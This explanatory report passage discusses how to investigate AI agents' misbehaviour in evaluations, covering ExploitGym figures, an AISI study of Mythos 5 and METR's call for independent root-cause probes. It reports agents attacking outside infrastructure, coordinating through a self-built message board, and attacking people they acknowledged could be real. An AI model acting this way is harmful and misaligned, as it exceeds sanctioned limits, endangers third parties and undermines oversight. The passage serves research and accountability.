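An evaluator who has attributed an act to the right run and the right model may still misjudge where the behaviour came from. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, places much of the responsibility on the people who set up the tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research company Apollo Research, replies in effect that models from several developers have done similar things, which suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training.

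OpenAI's figures give Mitchell considerable support. Its version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this unsolved group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. In preliminary experiments, the harness and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products cut the rate at which a model attacked outside infrastructure during the test more than 100-fold. A rate measured with one harness may therefore be badly wrong for the same model with another.

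AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives Hobbhahn some support. It re-created the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that nobody real was involved therefore does little to excuse the attacks. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other providers gave similar results. The five models that took no unsanctioned actions in July may have been partly lucky.

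Researchers disagree about how much to infer from a bad act before anyone has investigated it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad act alone does not show that a model is misaligned, because closer study of worrying behaviour has usually turned up benign explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such acts as important evidence of misalignment even when the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The two positions are compatible if evaluators treat the act as raising the odds of misalignment and then run an experiment to test the innocent explanation.

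METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the training runs that had reinforced the behaviour and assess whether the developer's planned remedy dealt with the cause. This takes far more access than METR had at OpenAI:

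| What METR's proposal requires | What METR had in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model |
| Complete transcripts or the original environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

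METR suggests ablation tests for an even more thorough investigation. In these tests, researchers remove part of the training data and measure how the resulting model's behaviour changes. OpenAI could test its own explanation by leaving out the attempts in which agents benefited from one another's notes. If the retrained model still built message boards, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete. Retraining a large model is expensive, and METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months even without retraining. It therefore also proposes quicker inquiries to establish the basic facts.

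Companies can refuse all of this. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They call for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and bring in outside specialists such as METR. To trace a behaviour to its origin in training, that body would also need to be able to compel companies to provide training data and stored models.
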